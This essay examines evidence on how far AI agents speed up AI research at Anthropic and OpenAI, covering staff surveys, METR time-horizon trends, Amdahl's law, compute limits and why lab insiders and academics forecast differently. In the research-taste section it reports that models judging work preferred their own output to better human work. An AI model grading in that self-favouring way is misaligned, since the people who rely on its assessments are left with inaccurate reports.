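| Quantity | With agents, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code Gita produces | 8 times |
| Her speed on a given piece of code | 4 times |
| Her total useful work | 1.25 times |
| AI progress, if all her colleagues gain as much | 1.09 times |

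Gita could truthfully tell a journalist that AI has made her eight times as productive, measured in lines of code, while her company's models were improving only 9% faster.

### Anthropic's code and its staff poll

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying only that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged production code in August.

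The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share of the code. Anthropic engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had typed the remaining fifth, engineers would have been writing on average about 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024, even though some had stopped writing code altogether. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's lines and that the remainder includes code generated by other software. But even a share of 100% wouldn't show how much faster the research goes. If agents wrote all of Gita's code, her useful work would still increase by only a quarter.

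The eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic is harder to dismiss as an accident because the figure had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and the company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. Anthropic still calls the rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

AI tools can greatly speed up individual tasks. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to find the obscure setting responsible, a task that would normally have taken a person two or three days. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's service for software developers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

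The second example also shows why speed is a poor guide to value. Anthropic lists those fixes among work that wouldn't have happened without Claude. If nobody was going to spend four years on them, they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. They may have been well worth doing once they took less time, but counting them as four years of extra work would exaggerate the gain.

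In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI models. The poll tried to count only the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic found large gains plausible but thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have considered how the question could mislead them.

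### What OpenAI's agents are worth to its staff

OpenAI measures how long its agents run. Until June 2026, their total running time was less than the working time of the research staff. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. In its November update, the company reported 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

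Running time is an input to the work, so it isn't any of the four kinds of speedup. A night an agent spends on a wrong idea adds as much to the total as a night spent fixing a serious bug. OpenAI also reported that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but noted that its computing power had also grown. It added that overall progress would probably not grow as fast as its figures on agent use.

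Success rates are more informative. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Better models may explain only part of the rise, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated and may have learned to choose suitable ones. Until at least the summer, more than half of the agents' successes on the longer tasks involved human help.

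The results also depended heavily on the type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. So two people at the same company could have different experiences of the same agent.

One question in OpenAI's November survey of 101 people came closer to measuring total useful work. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If they consider that an even trade, six people with the agents are worth ten without them, which makes each person's work worth about 1.7 times as much.

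That is a large gain, but far smaller than one would expect from the agents' running time. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, a researcher with 5.7 agent workdays would do the work of 6.7 people, and a team could lose 85% of its members and still get the same amount done. The median answer implies that eight hours of an agent's time is worth roughly one hour of a researcher's. This is a crude calculation from a hypothetical question, and respondents may have assumed they could still use older agents if they refused the trade, in which case the total benefit of AI would be larger.

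Outsiders can check a small part of OpenAI's work, because the code of its Codex agent is public. Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced changes estimated to take more than 24 hours. This is good evidence that some engineers now write code faster than anyone could without AI, but it doesn't show that every change was worth making.

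### Why people misjudge their own speed

METR's best-known result on uplift comes from a randomised trial in early 2025. METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

The slowdown measured in the trial is now out of date. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from the period of the trial, could manage software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A year later, Mythos Preview could manage tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. METR ran another trial in late 2025. Such trials are becoming more expensive because the extra effort of doing a task without AI keeps growing. Total useful work is also hard to measure in these trials, since people choose different tasks once they have AI.

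But people may still overestimate their speedup, even if AI now helps them. Suppose someone who reports working four times as fast is off by the same 40 percentage points as the developers in the trial. They think a task takes 25% of the time it would take without AI, but it really takes 65%, so they are about 1.5 times as fast. The error may be different with newer tools, but the example shows how much an honest report of a fourfold gain could overstate the real one.

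METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how METR phrased the question. In one version, METR asked how long it would take to produce equally valuable work without AI, and in another, how many copies of the respondent working without AI their team would need to hire to replace them.

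METR gives an example of how a claimed speedup can overstate AI's contribution to research. Someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI doesn't change the other 36 hours of work. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the person can claim to be 3.9 times as fast. But the website probably adds little to their research, since nobody would have spent 120 hours making it by hand.

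Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. METR examined public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly believes that this knowledge made them more accurate, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may be different. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample could overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

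The survey's respondents mostly worked outside the labs, and they reported working three times as fast with public tools in the same month that Anthropic's researchers said they produced four times as much with an unreleased model. The questions were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but people outside the labs evidently also feel that they work several times faster. The respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast that it would make their work only 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

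Lab insiders use the tools more heavily. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at customer prices, which few professors could afford. METR found that people who used AI more also reported larger gains. Daily experience could therefore shift insiders' forecasts more than academics', but some of the difference may come from enthusiasts choosing to use AI more.

### If the fourfold gain were real

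Greenblatt worked out what Anthropic's poll result would imply. On one straightforward reading, AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. By his rule, research would then be 2.15 times as fast and AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. He is unsure of the exponent in the rule, and finds values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Those would make AI progress 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast, respectively.

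He thought an effect that large was very unlikely. He roughly guessed that AI helped as much as making everyone work 1.55 times as fast, which by his rule speeds up AI progress by a little under 20%. He also believed Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would put the gain closer to 1.5 than to 4. A true fourfold gain would have made him expect automated research much sooner, mainly because it would mean current models were already more capable than he had realised.

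The poll result could also mean something weaker. Perhaps the company's work last week would have taken four times as long without AI, but that measure includes low-value work that people did only because AI made it quick. Or perhaps AI was as useful as having four times as many employees. That is less useful than having everyone work four times as fast, because a larger staff has to coordinate more and some work can't be divided.

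Anthropic doesn't seem to have taken the fourfold figure literally either. In the document it published with Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling the speed of AI progress would require about ten times the uplift it was seeing. If that uplift was fourfold, doubling the speed would take a fortyfold uplift, whereas Greenblatt's rule requires only 5.3. Either Anthropic thought the poll mostly captured people's impressions, or its view of how research turns into progress was very different from Greenblatt's. Redwood Research asked the company which it was.

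In the autumn, METR directly estimated the speed of AI progress at Anthropic and put it at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule, people would have to work about 3.8 times as fast to produce that speedup, which is close to what the staff had reported in March.

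The staff may therefore have been less wrong than Greenblatt thought, or their guess may have become roughly right as the models improved. Research takes time to improve finished models (METR, 2026), so some of the work behind the autumn scores was probably done in the spring. But with METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, the same calculation gives only about a twofold gain. Both estimates also rest on benchmarks where Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve.

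The answers from OpenAI's staff imply an even smaller speedup. By the same rule, if agents make a person worth 1.7 times as much, AI progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. The two companies may differ, the rule may be wrong, or the benchmark scores may be rising faster than the abilities they are supposed to measure. Because the estimates differ so much, insiders' impressions are decent evidence that AI is speeding up research but poor evidence of how much.

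### From a faster week to a forecast

Daily use is most informative about what AI can and can't do now. Someone who delegates hundreds of tasks learns which ones AI completes, which ones people have to fix, and how that has changed since the last model. Benchmarks rarely cover the messy tasks that make up much of the job. In interviews for OpenAI's November update, the company's staff complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. That claim is more relevant to full automation than the amount of code AI writes, because it concerns where the ideas come from.

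Such impressions can still mislead, because people notice some cases more than others. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers will remember the sessions where Claude could have helped, but they are much less likely to notice the good decisions it would have got wrong, because they had no reason to ask it.

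A correct measure of uplift would not give a date for full automation either. Even if agents wrote all of Gita's code instantly, she would still have 30 hours of other work each week. This is a simple case of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole. She also can't learn much from coding with agents about when they could do that other work.

Low uplift is just as weak a reason to think automated research is decades away, even for a professor who finds today's agents useless. Suppose an agent can complete a whole research project correctly 30% of the time, but nobody can tell which results are right without redoing most of the work. The agent would save Gita almost no time. If a later version got 99% right, she might stop checking, and she would then do almost none of the work on those projects.

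One researcher at OpenAI had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas. This is a prediction about future models, which nobody has used yet, though it may be right. An insider who expects agents to do their job by 2028 because agents already write their code is assuming that recent progress will continue and will reach the parts of the job agents can't yet do.

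## Extrapolating trends or looking for bottlenecks

People who agree about everything AI can do today can still disagree by twenty years about when research will be automated, because they forecast differently. Some measure how fast AI has been improving and assume the trend will continue. Others ask which parts of research AI can't do yet, and whether those parts will hold up the rest. Lab insiders lean towards extrapolating trends and academics towards looking for bottlenecks, though many people do both.

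### From a week's work to a month's

The trend argument starts from AI's time horizon, the length of the software tasks it can complete. This length has doubled at a fairly regular pace for years, and people who extrapolate the trend assume that it will keep doubling. A research project is a task that takes weeks or months, so they expect AI to be able to do research projects once its time horizon reaches that length, and they estimate the date from the pace of doubling.

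Time horizons doubled roughly every seven months until about 2024, and have doubled about every four months since. Anthropic illustrates the growth with its own models. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months.

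A work week is 40 hours and a month's work is about 160, so month-long tasks are two doublings beyond week-long ones. AI reaches them in July 2027 if each doubling takes four months, or in January 2028 if each takes seven.

Those dates assume that succeeding half the time is good enough. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours with 50% success and about three hours with 80% success, a ratio of at least five. If GPT-6 Astra has a ratio of five, it can do tasks of only up to eight hours with 80% success, and month-long tasks are 4.3 doublings away. The table also includes tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours, since some research projects last that long.

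| What AI can do | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | 2 | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | 4.3 | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| Year-long tasks, 50% success | 5.6 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| Year-long tasks, 80% success | 8 | July 2029 | July 2031 |

Even the last date is about 16 years before the surveyed authors' date of 2047. For year-long tasks to remain out of AI's reach until then, each doubling would have to take two and a half years. Someone who expects automated research in the late 2040s must therefore think that the trend will break rather than just slow down, or that AI could complete year-long tasks of METR's kind and still be unable to do research.

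### How solid the line is

The doubling time estimate has held up well so far. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizon estimates were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so it would move the dates in the table by five to eight months.

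Single estimates can be much noisier than that. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The test suite had too few long tasks to tell the best models apart, which is partly why METR has since added longer ones.

Another objection is that doubling a task's length doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

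Anthropic's models crossed that easy stretch between March 2024 and spring 2025, when their horizon doubled every 2.7 months on average. The stretch probably made their progress look faster than it was. But their horizon still doubled about every four months in the year after they passed it, so the recent pace doesn't depend on that stretch.

The trend could still slow down for other reasons. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because of limits on reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. A company can easily increase its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold while it is a small part of the computing budget, but not once it is half. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which is METR's latest figure, so the slowdown hasn't appeared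 yet.

Growth could also become faster than exponential. METR (2026) says there is a good argument that it eventually will, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have no upper limit on the length of tasks it could complete. But there is little data on how sharply growth would speed up, and some forecasts depend heavily on guesses about this.

### Benchmark tasks and real research

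The trend argument is weakest where it extrapolates from METR's tasks to research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that a program can score the results. The people who set the human times know nothing about the surrounding project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project well would probably need less time.

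METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole. In its January note, METR added that most months-long work requires collaboration, but that none of its tasks involves talking to a person. Even a three-year time horizon wouldn't show whether an AI could do a researcher's job without a manager.

When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its 50% time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the last group, although a 50% success rate might suggest that the model would probably succeed at any of these tasks within a few tries. If a research project contains one step of the kind that the model always fails, the model can't finish the project however many times it tries.

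Companies' own data shows how large the difference between benchmarks and real work may be. OpenAI's agents completed a little under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them in October, while METR's tasks lasting a full work week were within reach of GPT-6 Astra. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the length for OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the length for Google's. By Naam's numbers, OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

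A gap of that size matters less than it seems if it stays the same. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which adds 20 months to a forecast at the faster pace and about three years at the slower one. AI would still be able to do real month-long projects by the early 2030s.

Naam also found that between June and October, the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted, so the gap widened. This is a bigger problem for extrapolating trends, because if the gap keeps widening, forecasters can't date automated research by adding a fixed delay to the benchmark trend.

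Four months is a short period, however, and critics have objected that some of the tasks people give agents may be impossible. That could badly distort an 80% horizon, because if nobody could do 15% of the tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The internal figures are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do for researchers now, but weaker evidence about how fast the agents are improving.

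### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast. That part now takes 0.9 days. The rest still takes 10 days, so the whole project takes 10.9 days and goes 9.2 times as fast.

To generalise this, call the original time 1. Let *p* be the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* how many times as fast it does that share. The unaffected work takes 1 − *p* and the accelerated work takes *p*/*s*, which gives Amdahl's law:

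speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The table shows the 100-day project with *s* = 100, and what would happen if AI did its share instantly.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Days the project takes | Speed-up | Speed-up with instant AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.99 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 1 | 100 | No limit |

Someone looking for bottlenecks would care most about the difference between the last two columns. When AI does 90% of the work, making it infinitely fast raises the overall speed-up only from 9 to 10. Better coding agents would hardly matter at that point, because the work still done by people would take up nearly all the time.

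People who extrapolate trends can use the same table too. Raising AI's share from 90% to 99% makes the project more than five times as fast, so research could speed up modestly for years and then suddenly. The formula gives the speedup for each share but doesn't predict whether the share will keep rising, so people who accept it can still disagree about when AI research will be automated.

Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, people couldn't review it fast enough, so Claude now checks proposed changes too. When Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Companies have every reason to work on whatever is slowing them down, so a current bottleneck is not a safe basis for forecasting that automated research is decades away. But Anthropic's remaining bottlenecks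 increasingly involve judgement, such as choosing among ideas and projects when staff have come up with far more than the company can pursue.

### When chips run short

Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments, so Greenblatt's rule turned large gains in researchers' speed into much smaller gains in AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic. To double AI progress through better methods alone, researchers have to find those methods perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

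If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would have to work four times as fast to double that pace and nine times as fast to triple it, so doubling AI progress would require them to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra puts the present requirement at Anthropic nearer to ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

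In this model, a shortage of chips makes each further gain harder to achieve but never stops progress. A hundredfold increase in labour would still make discovery ten times as fast. In other models, chips limit progress more strictly. If a company's chips can run 1,000 experiments a month and it already runs 1,000 good ones, more researchers won't increase that number. They can only help by choosing better experiments or reducing the chip time each one needs, and if those gains run out, research stops accelerating.

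METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is some evidence against the stricter bottleneck models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the estimate rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold, since research sped up a lot before chips became the limit. It doesn't rule out a limit that matters later, which Davidson had always found more plausible. Some new methods may also work only in very large models, so even a brilliant automated researcher couldn't discover them without a larger computer.

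Davidson therefore took the report as strong evidence that full automation of AI R&D was closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate towards superintelligence. Many arguments about compute conflate these two claims. A shortage of chips limits the speed of research, so a company could hand all its research to AI and still go only three times as fast. The shortage affects forecasts of when automation will arrive mainly among people who expect AI to speed up its own development before then.

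### The case for waiting decades

The most developed argument for later dates is Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, which Epoch AI published in April 2025. Erdil, then a researcher there, gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, and a 30% chance of this happening within ten.

Erdil's first objection to the trend argument is that nobody has shown which trend to extend. Extending the trend in the share of US income that goes to workers would suggest that automation is a century or more away. People who expect automation within a few years mostly extrapolate from a vague sense of how impressive AI is, without knowing how impressive it has to be to do a whole job.

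Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue. Jobs that people could do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, which suggests roughly $20 trillion worldwide, since other countries have fewer such jobs. AI that did all this work might earn a similar amount. If the revenue of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion.

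Erdil considers the second figure far too pessimistic and expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. Internet companies are a precedent, since their revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and then growth slowed tenfold when the dotcom boom ended.

A separate calculation, based on computing power, also gives about 20 years. Computers are billions of times as fast as people at arithmetic and about a thousand times as fast at translation, but in 2025 they were less than ten times as fast at work as agents. Erdil expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks that human brains do well. To do all remote work, AI would then need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in about 20 years $10 trillion a year would be more than enough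 to buy that much.

None of this applies if AI can automate its own development first and improve quickly from there. Erdil thinks that is unlikely, partly because compute and data would limit progress. He also thinks a researcher's job is as messy as other jobs, so AI R&D shouldn't be much easier to automate than remote work in general. He calls these arguments "not very strong" and gives about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress becomes ten times as fast within a decade without much growth in computing power.

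That last part of the argument has held up worst. Erdil didn't expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right about Anthropic, it has already accelerated substantially, while most of the economy looks much the same. The rest of the argument has held up better, but it is more relevant to remote work than to AI R&D. Chip revenue depends on how quickly banks and hospitals adopt AI, but a lab can automate its own research without waiting for them.

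### Whether AI can acquire research taste

The most disputed step is research taste, the skill of judging which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. AI R&D can't be fully automated until AI acquires this skill, because people will still have to choose the directions. Few people can name another part of research that AI couldn't do once it had taste.

Anthropic's best evidence comes from the 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, suggested a better next step 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With so few moments, chance could move either figure by about eight points, so the models have probably improved, but it is hard to tell by how much.

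Neither figure means that a model has better taste than the researchers, since the models did better only about 20% of the time in the comparison set of strong decisions. If every decision is either unhelpful or strong, and the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, the model would match the researcher overall only if two out of three of the researcher's decisions were unhelpful, and someone who went wrong that often wouldn't keep their job at a frontier lab.

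A copy of Claude also did the judging, and it may have favoured Claude's work. In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. Anthropic's judge didn't always favour Claude, since it sided with the researchers about 80% of the time in the comparison set, but it could still have favoured Claude in close cases.

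None of the six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These are failures of taste more than of technical skill. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra when people graded the work, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. A forecast that extended the trend in that index would miss this difference, which matters a great deal for research.

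In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers closed 23%. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, which seems to be evidence against a bottleneck in research taste. But they may not have needed much taste, because an hour of their work cost only about $22 and an automatic score showed them how well each idea had worked, so they could succeed by trying many ideas.

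Taste matters more when each attempt takes a lot of computing power. Nobody can test a hundred ideas in full-size training runs, so researchers have to judge from small experiments which ones will still work in a large model. The agents' trouble with larger models suggests that they didn't solve this part of the problem. The two main bottlenecks, taste and computing power, are connected because taste is partly a way of saving computing power, and a lab with unlimited chips could get by with much less taste.

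The evidence so far suggests that AI has some research taste when working on problems that people have defined, and that this taste is improving. There is much less evidence that it can choose the problems itself.

### What would change forecasters' minds

Asking people how a hypothetical result would change their forecasts can reveal what they disagree about. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the small pilot study of AI forecasting specialists and superforecasters, used this method for forecasts of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress included both greater computing power and better algorithms.

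| Hypothetical result | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters' median more than doubled, while the specialists' hardly moved, and the gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5. The groups had apparently disagreed mostly about how capable AI would become, and less about what a capable AI would do to the pace of research. Evidence about AI's capabilities could therefore bring the two sides closer together. But news that AI had beaten people at day-long research tasks would have made little difference to either group, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

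But both groups thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely, even if AI could outdo researchers on month-long projects. People who extrapolate trends are trying to predict when AI will reach that milestone. Most participants must have thought that something would still hold research back, or that 2029 was too soon for the effects to show.

The groups also disagreed about a stronger hypothetical result, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The specialists thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. METR warns that some of the group figures are fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

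### One result, two readings

METR's November tests included work that requires judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR staff considered none of these evaluations useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

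Someone looking for bottlenecks will notice that METR couldn't use any of the designs. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. But the models went from clearly failing to borderline in a year, and someone extrapolating that trend will expect them to pass comfortably in another year.

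Both read the result correctly but disagree about whether the remaining work resembles the work AI has already taken over. Suppose research consists of ten kinds of work, and that AI could do four of them a year ago and can do eight now. At that rate, it will be able to do the other two in six months. But if AI took over the eight kinds with the quickest feedback first, its speed so far is weak evidence of how soon it will do the last two. And if those two take up a fifth of researchers' time, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of five until AI can do them as well.

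Anthropic suggests that taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. It also admits that present training methods may never produce good judgement, and that its exponential curves could turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. Anthropic thinks S-curves are unlikely because none of the curves has bent yet. That is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as METR points out, the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so the data can't show whether or where the curve will level off.

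The two sides also choose different evidence. Cotra uses METR's report on Anthropic and concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam concludes from OpenAI's and Google's figures that such extrapolations are badly wrong. Anthropic could simply be ahead, but it hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't compare the companies properly.

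A multi-year trend in AI's performance on judgement tasks would be much more useful than another doubling of the time horizon on tasks that a program can score. Steady improvement would undermine the strongest reason for expecting a long wait, or a plateau the early dates that people reach by extrapolating trends. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects trends on judgement tasks to remain hard to establish.

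## Who joins the labs and what each workplace encourages

People who expect AI to take over AI research within a few years have more reason to want a job at a frontier lab than people who think the field needs decades of new ideas. Insiders and academics could therefore disagree before they start work. Their workplaces may widen the gap if lab researchers mostly hear from colleagues who expect current trends to continue, while academics mostly hear from colleagues who look for what current systems lack.

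### Interviews at labs and universities

Field and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two groups. They interviewed 25 people, including seven lab researchers, nine academics and four former insiders, and asked whether there was already a fairly clear path to automating AI research or whether large obstacles remained. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path. Academics were more divided, and more of them named major obstacles. The former insiders had mixed views, and the participants from nonprofits and the rest of industry mostly saw obstacles.

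Field later reported that 12 of the 21 people who gave a clear answer expected scaling trends to continue until AI could match human researchers. Even if all seven lab researchers were among the 12, so were five of the other 14 people (36%). By contrast, Fortune (2025) reports that over three quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. The questions differ, but the interviewees outside the labs were apparently more optimistic about scaling than AI researchers in general, which makes sense because recruitment favoured people already interested in the subject. A random sample of professors might have disagreed with the lab staff even more.

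However, groups this small can differ by chance. For example, if six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path, shuffling the 16 people at random would still put at least six of those ten in the lab group about one time in eight. The groups also differed in seniority. All the lab participants were research scientists, while five of the nine academics were PhD students.

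The researchers' method of sorting the answers is another weakness. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, so a second reader might have found different ones. The researchers had Anthropic's model Claude read each transcript and place the participant in a category such as "clear path". The sample prompt in their paper includes the type of organisation the participant works for. If the prompt for this question did too, Claude may have read an ambiguous answer as more optimistic when it came from someone at a lab.

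### What people can say at work

All seven lab researchers said they and their colleagues regularly discuss AI that improves itself, and that their companies encourage this. One was impressed that leaders raised worries about it themselves. Another said even colleagues who aren't "believers in AGI" discuss it at work. Academics often said they had given the subject little thought, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

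Some participants thought academics had reasons to avoid the subject. A PhD student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discuss the same ideas freely. A lab researcher, guessing from outside academia, thought academics feared losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. The same professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, so the culture doesn't determine everyone's opinion.

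Participants also pointed to people's past experience with AI. One former insider said that people at labs remember what AI was like two and four years ago and which objections from that time turned out to be false. Academics remember decades of promises about AI that came to nothing. Both histories are real, and which one a person mostly hears about will probably affect their forecast.

People aren't always reliable guides to what other groups think. Interview participants who knew Chinese AI research reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. A professor from China said that Chinese companies just want to use AI to make money. But in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents. Although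 Asia includes more than China, and a person can expect capable machines without expecting an explosion, few readers of the interviews would have predicted this result.

The interviewees also attributed the difference to believers moving from universities to labs, and the more sceptical ones said that companies exaggerate to please investors.

### How a minority becomes a majority

A selection effect can make the views of two groups differ widely even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect automated AI research soon. If one in ten of them joins a lab, but only one in fifty of the other 800 does, the labs employ 20 researchers who expect it soon and 16 who don't. That means 56% of lab researchers expect it soon, compared with 20% of the whole field.

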